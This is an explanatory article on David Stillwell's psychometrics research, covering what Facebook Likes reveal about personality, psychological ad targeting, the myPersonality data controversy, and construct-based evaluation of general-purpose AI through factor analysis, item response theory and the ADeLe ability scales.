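# David Stillwell on using psychometrics to evaluate general-purpose AI

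## Who is David Stillwell, and what did his Facebook research show?

David Stillwell is Professor of Computational Social Science at Cambridge Judge Business School and Academic Director of the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. Computational social science uses large digital datasets, such as social media posts or card payments, to study how people behave. Stillwell is best known for showing, with several co-authors, how much a person's Facebook activity reveals about their personality. More recently he has applied psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to AI systems as well.

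Stillwell trained as a psychologist at the University of Nottingham and completed a doctorate on decision making there in 2012, according to the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's profile *Dr David Stillwell*. Even as an undergraduate, he believed that nobody could understand psychology without a lot of data, as he recalls in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Meet our leading MBA professors* (2023). He was able to collect that data through Facebook.

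### The terms of psychometrics

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological properties that nobody can observe directly. A teacher, for example, has to infer a pupil's mathematical ability from behaviour, such as answers to a maths test. Psychometricians call such an unobserved property a construct, and they assume that it underlies a range of behaviours. The same mathematical ability should help the pupil with both fractions and a shop bill.

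A test of a construct has to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. If a pupil scores 80 on a maths test on Monday and 45 on Friday, having learned and forgotten nothing in between, the test is unreliable. Validity is how far a test measures what it claims to measure. If every question on the maths test sits inside a long story, a good mathematician who reads slowly will do badly, so the test partly measures reading. It may still be perfectly reliable, because slow readers will do badly every time. Predictive validity is the narrower matter of how well the scores forecast something outside the test, such as later marks on an engineering course.

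Personality traits are constructs too. The standard model, the Big Five, describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements describe them. They express reliability and predictive validity as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion.

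### What Likes reveal about a person

In the summer of 2007, between his first degree and his master's, Stillwell built a Facebook application named myPersonality as a side project. Users took real psychometric tests and saw their results immediately. Most of it was free, but Stillwell earned some money from advertisements and a premium test. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, more than 6 million people took part over five years, and about 40% of them also opted in to share data from their Facebook profiles. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist then at Cambridge, developed the project with him. The database was unusual because researchers rarely had both test scores and a long record of ordinary behaviour for the same people.

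The Like, which Facebook users click to endorse a band, film, brand or slogan, proved the most useful part of that record. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) examined how much Likes reveal about people. They built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had clicked. They then used singular-value decomposition to compress the columns into 100 components, each a pattern of Likes that tend to go together, and regression models to estimate each personal attribute from a user's position on those components. To check the estimates, they repeatedly fitted the models to nine-tenths of the sample and tested them on the remaining tenth.

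For attributes with two values, the reported accuracy was 95% for telling African American from white users, 93% for men from women, 88% for gay from straight men, 85% for Democrats from Republicans and 82% for Christians from Muslims. It was lowest, at 60%, for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

These percentages are values of the AUROC, a measure of how well predictions separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.88 means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model will rank the two correctly 88 times in 100. In practice, the model would have to classify men one at a time, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the scores for gay and straight men form two bell curves of equal width, and the analyst sets the cut-off so that the model classifies the same share of each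 group correctly, that share is about 80%. Out of 1,000 men, the model would then flag as gay roughly 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 straight men, so about six in seven of the men it flagged would be straight. The group-level finding stands, but it does not justify a confident conclusion about any one person.

Kosinski and colleagues warned that even a mistaken prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life in the wrong setting. Avoiding revealing Likes doesn't offer much protection. Fewer than 5% of the users they labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on popular but less informative Likes such as "Britney Spears". Some associations had no evident explanation. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

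Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence, and between 0.17 and 0.30 for the remaining traits and for satisfaction with life. If scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.43 place a person on the correct side of the average about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

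The abstract nonetheless describes the result for openness as close to the accuracy of a standard personality test. The study used a short, 20-item questionnaire, and when the same people answered its openness questions twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50. That is low reliability for a personality test, so predictions from Likes came close to a weak standard. For the other traits, their accuracy was roughly half the questionnaire's reliability.

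*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a computer's judgments of people's personalities with those of people who knew them. The sample was 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire, and the computer estimated their answers from their Likes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, users invited friends and relatives to fill in a 10-item questionnaire about them. Of the participants, 17,622 were rated by one friend or relative and another 14,410 by two.

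The computer's estimates correlated with people's own answers at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgements. The computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a spouse was still more accurate than the computer for a typical user.

By the same bell-curve arithmetic, the computer, with a correlation of 0.56, places a person on the right side of the average about 69 times in 100, and a friend, with a correlation of 0.49, does so about 66 times. With tens of thousands of participants, that gap is statistically solid, but it would be hard to notice in a single case. "Accurate" here means close to what people say about themselves. This measure may favour the computer, because researchers had fitted its model to that kind of answer, while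 a friend may notice things that a person does not admit. Youyou and colleagues partly met this objection by checking outcomes beyond the questionnaire, and found that the computer's judgements also predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' did.

Pooled results from other research are more modest. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Stillwell has also treated the matter as unsettled, asking in the abstract of a talk, *A zero-item personality test?* (University of Twente), whether such predictions are reliable, valid and unbiased, and whether anyone should use them in practice.

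### From prediction to persuasion

If Likes indicate personality, advertisers can use them to match messages to the personality of their audience, a practice called psychological targeting. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, including Stillwell, tested it on Facebook users in three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people.

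Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality database to calculate the average personality of the users who had each Like. "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introversion, while "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion. They then bought adverts aimed at people with at least one such Like. They never saw data on the individuals who received the adverts.

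The first campaign promoted a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40, with five adverts for introverts and five for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app to Americans high or low in openness. In both, each audience received matching and mismatching adverts, with these results:

| Product | Audience | Advert designed for | People reached | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 reached |
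|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 16 |
| Beauty retailer | Introverts | Extraverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8 |
| Beauty retailer | Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14 |
| Beauty retailer | Extraverts | Introverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11 |
| Crossword app | High openness | High openness | 29,277 | 140 | 478 |
| Crossword app | High openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 149 | 537 |
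| Crossword app | Low openness | Low openness | 18,210 | 174 | 956 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 37 | 415 |

Women who saw a matching beauty advert were 1.54 times as likely to buy, although no more likely to click. For the crossword app, matching raised the odds of an install by 31%, but nearly all of that increase came from the audience low in openness. Among people high in openness, the mismatching advert did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. A third campaign, for a puzzle game whose players tended to be introverted, compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with gentler text about winding down after a hard day. The gentler text produced 374 installs per 100,000 people reached, compared with 324 for the usual text.

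The 54% rise was small in absolute terms. Matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 in every 100,000 women, or one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 women reached. That can be worth a good deal to a company that advertises to millions, though it barely changed any particular woman's chance of buying.

Researchers also dispute what caused the difference. In a randomised experiment, chance alone decides who sees which version, but Facebook's advertising system delivers each advert to the users within the advertiser's chosen audience that it predicts will respond. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued in a 2018 letter to the journal that the introverts who saw the introverted advert may therefore have differed, in ways that affect buying, from the introverts who saw the extraverted one. Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly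 unlikely to explain their effects. Their original analysis had controlled for age and, for the crossword app, gender.

The objection still has force, because controls for age and gender cannot remove unrecorded differences. The table also shows that delivery was uneven: in the audience low in openness, the matching crossword advert reached twice as many people as the mismatching one. This does not prove that the two groups differed in character. *The A-B Test Deception*, a later work on advertising experiments, treats this as a general problem and calls it "divergent delivery". The safest reading of the 2017 study is that matched adverts, together with Facebook's delivery system, sold more, but how much of the gain was due to psychology remains an open question.

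In 2017 the method still needed designers and copywriters to produce each version of an advert. Language models remove most of that cost. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across studies with 1,788 participants that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. Warnings may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political adverts matched to people's personality kept their persuasive advantage even when shown beside a pop-up notice.

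In a much larger test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation seems to work, but its effect is small. Giving a model personal information about its reader added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to pack the conversation with facts had much larger effects.

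### The ban on myPersonality and the Cambridge Analytica affair

In 2018, two collections of Facebook data linked to the University of Cambridge became public controversies within weeks of each other, and press coverage often conflated them. One was myPersonality. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, had gathered the other for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, using his app This Is Your Digital Life. The app also collected information about its users' Facebook friends, most of whom had never heard of it. The data covered as many as 87 million people, according to a US Senate committee's question in Facebook's *Questions for the Record* (2018).

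Kogan approached the Psychometrics Centre about working with SCL Group, Cambridge Analytica's parent company. Stillwell declined to share the myPersonality data because he had collected it for academic purposes. The parties then discussed having Kogan gather new data and run it through the Centre's prediction models, but SCL thought the price was too high and Kogan went ahead alone. Kogan later said that SCL had never used any data or models from the Centre. Kosinski complained to the university about Kogan's conduct and gave documents to *The Guardian*, which broke the story in December 2015.

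Official inquiries dealt mainly with Kogan's data. In 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000 for failing to protect its users' information, which Facebook later paid without admitting liability. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users, because the app promised not to collect identifying details and then took their Facebook user IDs. A British parliamentary committee condemned targeting that plays on people's fears as "more invasive than obviously false information", as quoted in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). But the Information Commissioner told Parliament in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly well known, and that the company had played no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

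The trouble with myPersonality was how its owners shared the data. Researchers could apply for access to records without names, and about 280 people obtained it, some of them at technology companies, according to Digital Trends. In May 2018 the magazine *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password had been publicly available online. Fortune (2018) reports that someone unconnected with the project had accidentally left them in a code archive. The Week's *Another Facebook data leak exposed sensitive information on 3 million users* reports that for four years anyone who found them could have downloaded the personal data of about 3 million users, including the results of intimate questionnaires.

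Facebook had already suspended the app on 7 April, and banned it on 22 August. In *An Update on Our App Investigation* (Archibong, 2018), the company said it banned myPersonality for not agreeing to an audit and for sharing information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said it would notify roughly 4 million people that their information might have been misused. It had no evidence that the app had accessed data on their friends, which is the main difference from Kogan's project.

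Stillwell rejected nearly all of this. "There was no misuse of personal data," he said in a statement, according to KSL's *Facebook bans quiz app, pulls its security app over privacy*. He said users had consented and his team had fully anonymised the data before academics used it. He denied refusing an audit. The app had been out of use since 2012, so he called the ban "nonsensical and purely for PR reasons". He also pointed out that Facebook had certified the app as compliant soon after its launch and had long known about the research, according to the BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* (2018).

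He had a good case on the timing and on Facebook's prior knowledge, and Facebook's announcement named no instance of actual misuse. His claim that the data were fully anonymous is harder to accept. *New Scientist* found that the records held enough personal characteristics for someone to match them to named individuals. The files also contained status updates from about 150,000 users, and anyone could search for the text of an update to try to find who wrote it.

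## Why measure underlying abilities instead of benchmark scores?

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), Stillwell and six co-authors proposed applying psychometrics to systems such as ChatGPT, which attempt whatever task a user describes. Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia started the project, Xiting Wang and Liming Jiang wrote the early drafts, and Stillwell helped conceive the idea and plan the argument. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a revised version in 2026.

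Researchers usually evaluate general-purpose AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the share of correct answers. Wang and colleagues want evaluators to measure the constructs behind the answers, such as reasoning ability, an approach they call construct-oriented evaluation.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks suit systems with one job. Wang and colleagues accept that if the aim is a program that drives a car safely, evaluators should simply test its driving, as examiners do with people. But a general-purpose system has no fixed job. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, includes some on biology and medicine, but a medical assistant will meet situations those tasks don't cover. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks do not predict performance on new tasks.

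They also think benchmarks lack explanatory power. A developer can't tell from a score of 70% whether the system failed the other 30% because it lacked knowledge, reasoned badly or misread the questions. Finally, they criticize the quality of benchmarks. Scores are unreliable because a small change to a prompt can alter them, and it is often unclear what a benchmark measures.

Medicine offers some direct evidence on whether benchmark scores predict real-world performance. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, examined MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They paired each question with ten patient cases from a large academic medical centre, choosing cases in which the doctor's notes recorded the same drug or diagnosis as the correct answer. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the exam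 questions but only 28% of the real cases. Meta's Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, so it did worse than GPT-4 on the exam but better on the real cases. On cases matched to exam questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4's accuracy was 29%, barely above its overall rate. Across the seven models with published figures, exam accuracy and real-case accuracy were practically uncorrelated (r is about −0.06).

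Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The two tests also aren't fully comparable, because only the exam offers a choice of answers and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes. But the results are a good reason not to treat an exam score as a forecast of clinical performance.

Scores on one benchmark predict scores on others fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. A system that beats its rivals at mathematics will therefore probably beat them at coding too. This helps a buyer choose between systems, but it is much less help to a hospital that wants to know which cases its chosen system will get wrong. The complaint about benchmarks' predictive power is most convincing for this second kind of question.

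### From a construct to a validated test

Wang and colleagues describe their alternative in three stages, and illustrate each with a general medical assistant.

In the first stage, evaluators identify the constructs that matter. For the medical assistant, these might be communication skills and clinical reasoning. Evaluators can start from theory, for example by collecting expert opinions anonymously until a consensus forms (the Delphi method). They can also start from data and look for patterns in how systems perform, much as psychologists arrived at the Big Five by analysing a vast number of words for personality. The constructs need not be typical of humans. Confabulation, the tendency to make things up, is common in AI systems but in humans is confined to a small group with neurological conditions. Other constructs need a new definition. For an AI system, the authors would define emotional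 intelligence as recognising and responding to people's emotions, without including awareness of one's own.

The second stage is measurement. Test items should measure the target construct and as little else as possible, so a test of communication skills should not depend on spatial reasoning. Items can be abstract, such as a number sequence to continue, or they can simulate a real situation. Stillwell and his coauthors warn against simply borrowing tests written for people, which may not measure the same thing in a machine.

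Evaluators then validate the test. They check its reliability by repeating it and seeing whether different items and human raters give consistent results. They check its validity by comparing the scores with other measures. Critical thinking scores, for example, should correlate with skill in argument and much less with spatial reasoning. The medical assistant's communication score should also predict outcomes such as how satisfied its users are (predictive validity).

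Construct tests consist of tasks, as benchmarks do, so the contrast between them is less sharp than the terms suggest. They differ in why evaluators chose the tasks and in the evidence that the scores indicate more than performance on those tasks.

### Finding constructs with factor analysis

Factor analysis is the main technique for finding constructs in data. It starts from the correlations between test scores. If the models that do well at algebra also do well at logic puzzles, while their scores for summarising news articles follow a different pattern, a single factor may lie behind the algebra and the puzzles and another behind the summaries. The analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors plus an error:

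score = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + λ₃F₃ + error

Each F is a model's level on one factor, and each λ, called a loading, is that factor's weight in the task. Stillwell's earlier work similarly compressed thousands of Facebook Likes into 100 components, but here researchers also try to interpret the factors as abilities.

Wang and colleagues cite the example of *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote. Burnell's team analysed the scores of 29 language models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public benchmark collection. Three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total after rounding. This means that three numbers per model could reproduce most of the differences in the 27 scores.

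The researchers named the factors by looking at which tasks loaded on them. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, loaded at 0.96 on one factor and almost zero on the others, so they called that factor reasoning. Summarising BBC articles loaded at 0.91 on a factor they called comprehension. The third factor, language modelling, covered tasks such as predicting the next word of a text.

Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor but lower on the language modelling factor. A single overall score would hide that trade-off, which is a reason to explain performance by underlying abilities.

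The statistical support was weaker than the 82% suggests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models. A second analysis using Bayesian methods, which cope better with small samples, gave much the same factors. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on OpenAI's two largest InstructGPT models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. By the published scores, those two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. Without them, the analysis might not have found the same factor.

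Later studies have found different numbers of factors. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a related method and found one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models typically were at the time.

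The answers differ partly because factor analysis can only detect abilities on which the sampled models differ. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, the analysis won't find a reading factor, even if every task requires reading. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers that includes Stillwell, Sun and Hernández-Orallo, makes this objection to factor analysis of AI systems. They argue that human abilities have a stable structure, while each generation of AI models brings a new population. The choice of tests also matters, since a collection of mostly mathematics and reasoning problems is unlikely to reveal a factor for empathy. The team's alternative is ADeLe, a set of scales for abilities that researchers define in advance.

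Krakauer's figures show how much the population of models might matter. On the same four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to release specialised reasoning models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

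A factor may also reflect something other than an ability. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor can largely reflect model size, as Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. In Burnell's data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

### Scoring answers with item response theory

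Once evaluators have a construct and a set of questions, they need a way to turn answers into a measurement. Wang and colleagues recommend item response theory, or IRT, which gives the probability that a test-taker will answer a particular question correctly. In a common version, that probability is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates test-takers whose ability lies above its difficulty from those below. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chances for a system with an ability of 1 are as follows:

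| Discrimination | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| a = 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

If all the questions have a discrimination of 1, this system would score about 43% on a benchmark split equally between questions of difficulty 0 and difficulty 3. It would score 12% on a benchmark with only the harder questions, although its ability is the same. A raw score mixes the system's ability with the test's difficulty, and IRT separates the two.

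Measuring underlying abilities lets evaluators compare systems that took different tests, as long as the questions are on a common scale. They can therefore replace old questions that may have leaked into training data. They can also choose questions whose difficulty is close to a system's ability, which reveal more about it than very easy or very hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the theory to 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict the models' performance from 1–3% of the questions. However, these predictions were for the same benchmarks, not for a new kind of task.

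Wang and colleagues write that IRT can predict success even on unseen questions, but this requires knowing how difficult the question is. Evaluators normally estimate difficulty from other test-takers' answers, which don't exist for a question nobody has attempted. If a medical assistant with an ability of 1 receives a novel request whose difficulty could be anywhere from 0 to 3, its developers' forecast chance of success could be anywhere from 73% to 12%. To narrow that range, they would have to judge the difficulty from the content of the request.

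The estimates can also be unstable. Standard IRT tools come from human testing, where many people answer a modest number of questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and far fewer models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods sometimes became unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could produce unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

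### The case of medical AI

Stillwell and several of the same co-authors develop the medical example further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a viewpoint for doctors and health researchers (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). They ask readers to imagine hiring a junior doctor, "Dr. A.I.", who has excellent exam results. A medical practice would want to know more than that. In Britain, for example, new doctors take both a knowledge test and a practical assessment of how they handle clinical scenarios.

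Two AI systems can have the same percentage of correct answers while one makes harmless mistakes and the other dangerous ones. GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but language models sometimes picked "prohibited choices" on them, options that a doctor must always avoid. *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) gives the example of euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

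In the same article, Stillwell stresses how unpredictable medical practice is, asking "Who knows what the next patient will bring in". He says evaluation methods "still have a long way to go".

Some relevant abilities don't suit a written exam. To measure empathy, Sun and colleagues suggest having a chatbot talk to an actor who plays a patient with tragic news. A joke might comfort a friend who is feeling low, but it would be out of place here. Human raters would score the conversation, and evaluators would report how closely the raters agreed. Since such a test has no answer key, developers are less likely to have trained the system on the answers. Sun and colleagues would also keep benchmarks and use psychometric methods to improve and interpret them.

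They also propose a rule for deciding when a doctor should check an AI system's output. The clinic rejects the output if the evaluation predicts that the system will probably fail on the case, accepts it if the evaluation predicts a clear success, and has a professional review only the borderline cases. This could save a lot of time, but it depends on very accurate predictions. Suppose a clinic accepts every output with a predicted success rate of at least 95%. Even if the predictions are correct on average, up to one in 20 of the unchecked outputs could be wrong. A single probability also treats a trivial slip and a prohibited treatment as the same kind of failure, which is a weakness they found in exam scores. They do say that decisions should account for the stakes, which would mean a much stricter threshold for some cases than for others.

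### Can constructs replace tests of the task itself?

Wang and colleagues claim that if an AI system proves excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, evaluators can "confidently predict" its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. They say this holds "even in medical practices yet to be developed".

Neither their paper nor the medical viewpoint reports a new experiment to support this. The evidence they cite for prediction comes from people. For instance, cognitive ability and self-esteem predict students' grades, and personality predicts health and job satisfaction. Expecting the same of machines is an extrapolation. A person who reasons well in an exam usually has many other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question, but an AI system that reasons well may lack them.

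Stillwell and his co-authors use this difference to criticise licensing exams, which predict the performance of human doctors better than that of AI systems. The same criticism applies to a test of clinical reasoning until someone shows that its scores predict how AI systems behave in a clinic. Their own third stage requires this check, which involves observing systems as they work on real or realistic tasks. Confident predictions could come only after that testing, so they could not replace it.

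The viewpoint presents the three factors from the 2023 factor analysis as a basis for predicting performance on unseen tasks. Burnell and colleagues wrote more cautiously that ability estimates could serve this purpose if researchers knew which abilities a new task required, and they did not test any such predictions. The factors explained 82% of the variance in scores already in the dataset, but that is a different and easier problem than predicting performance on unseen tasks.

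Kearns's thesis provides more direct support. It combines factor analysis with scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. In the combined method, a model's size influences its abilities, which influence its scores. This method predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than one based on scaling laws alone. Underlying abilities can therefore help predict results on some benchmarks from results on others, but predicting how a model will perform on a hospital ward is a much bigger step.

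### What counts as one test-taker?

Psychometricians distinguish differences between people from changes in one person's performance, such as doing slightly worse on a bad day. Wang and colleagues concede that this distinction is less clear with AI. They ask whether a model told to answer as a nurse and then as a lawyer is like one person taking the test twice or two people taking it once each. They also ask whether a model is still the "same person" after further training, and whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to the same population.

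They tentatively suggest treating a system as one person if its scores change little from one setting to another, and as a population if the scores change a lot. Human data could indicate how much change counts as a lot, though the authors say this needs more research.

A study of hundreds of models may contain much less independent evidence than a study of hundreds of people. For example, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applied IRT to the results of about 1,000 public-leaderboard models on a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from just 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the study, this does not harm estimates of question difficulty, but it inflates figures wherever researchers count models.

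Prompts create a similar difficulty. Giving a system a persona might consistently raise its scores, perhaps by activating a second construct that the test was not meant to measure, which would be a validity problem. Rewording a question might instead push individual answers up or down at random without changing the average, which would be a reliability problem. Wang and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet tell which prompts will have which effect. There is also no agreement on whether evaluators should use prompts that ordinary users write or prompts that bring out a system's best performance.

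The authors ask whether evaluators should revise a test that gives unstable results or developers should fix the system. For a medical assistant, developers would have to do at least some of the work, because patients will describe the same symptom in many different ways.

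## Do ability scales explain and predict AI performance better?

Wang and colleagues had no experiment showing that measuring abilities helps predict how an AI system will do on new tasks. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is an attempt to provide that evidence. Its developers rate how much of each ability a question requires, estimate how much of each ability a model has, and compare the two.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Stillwell is one of 26 authors, and Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo led the work. The preprint's PDF omits Stillwell's name, but its online listing and the published version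 include it.

### Rating what a question requires

The first version of ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two, atypicality and volume, describe things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. A question with ten easy sums has more volume than a question with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

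Each of the 18 scales gives a demand level from 0 to 5 or above. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The team wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they adopted the rule of thumb that about one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on.

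The team wrote a rubric for each scale, describing every level and giving three examples of each. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. One question about a 58-year-old man, for instance, received a 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), a 4 for natural science, a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. Unlike standard item response theory, this method can score a question that nobody has attempted.

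To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They measured agreement with r_WG, an index on which 0 is what random ratings would produce, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. They then discussed their larger disagreements and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression.

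The index's standard formula gives about 0.86 for two raters who differ by one level on four out of five questions and agree on the rest. That much agreement is enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer. The human raters also had a stake in the project, and outsiders might read the rubrics differently.

### From answers to an ability profile

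The team gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on every scale. Most questions require several abilities at once, so to help isolate one, the researchers limited the other demands. For level 3 of natural science, for example, they kept only questions on which no other demand was above 3. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results on each scale and defined the model's ability as the level at which its chance of success is 50%. A model's 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

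Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to measure that ability. If the researchers included each level 5 question in the test hundreds of times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues use a simplified example with four abilities to show how a profile explains failure. A model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but the question requires a 4 on the second and the model has only a 2. They predict that the model will fail because of this shortfall.

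This explanation assumes that strengths cannot make up for a weakness, but the team's own results cast some doubt on that. They tested a formula that predicts success directly from a profile, without any training. It turns each gap between ability and demand into a probability, using the item response theory formula with a discrimination of 1. For the four abilities above, the probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. It then combines these with the chance of guessing correctly, using a kind of average that gives extra weight to low values. The version that predicted best gives them a little extra weight. Applied to these four probabilities alone, it puts the chance of success at 57%, so success is more likely than failure despite the 12%.

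*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that ADeLe's method can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a question requires a 4 in formal science and a 3 in natural science, and a model has a 6 and a 1. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know enough natural science, but the method counts this as a failure in formal science and leaves the question out when estimating natural science. The more uneven a model's abilities are, the more misleading its profile could be.

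### What the scales showed about benchmarks and models

Many benchmarks turned out to require abilities that they were not meant to test. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable levels of most of the other abilities. Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Several tests of reasoning about time, such as TimeQA, have few hard questions, so they can't measure the limits of a strong model's ability.

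In a 2026 commentary, the ADeLe Team gave 14 benchmarks a validity percentage, which appears to be the overlap between the scales a benchmark is claimed to measure and those it does measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including sets of questions from the SAT and LSAT admissions tests. Those zeros probably overstate the problem, because benchmark designers don't describe their aims in terms of ADeLe's scales and somebody has to translate them. Three of the nine were also designed to test reasoning about time, for which ADeLe has no scale.

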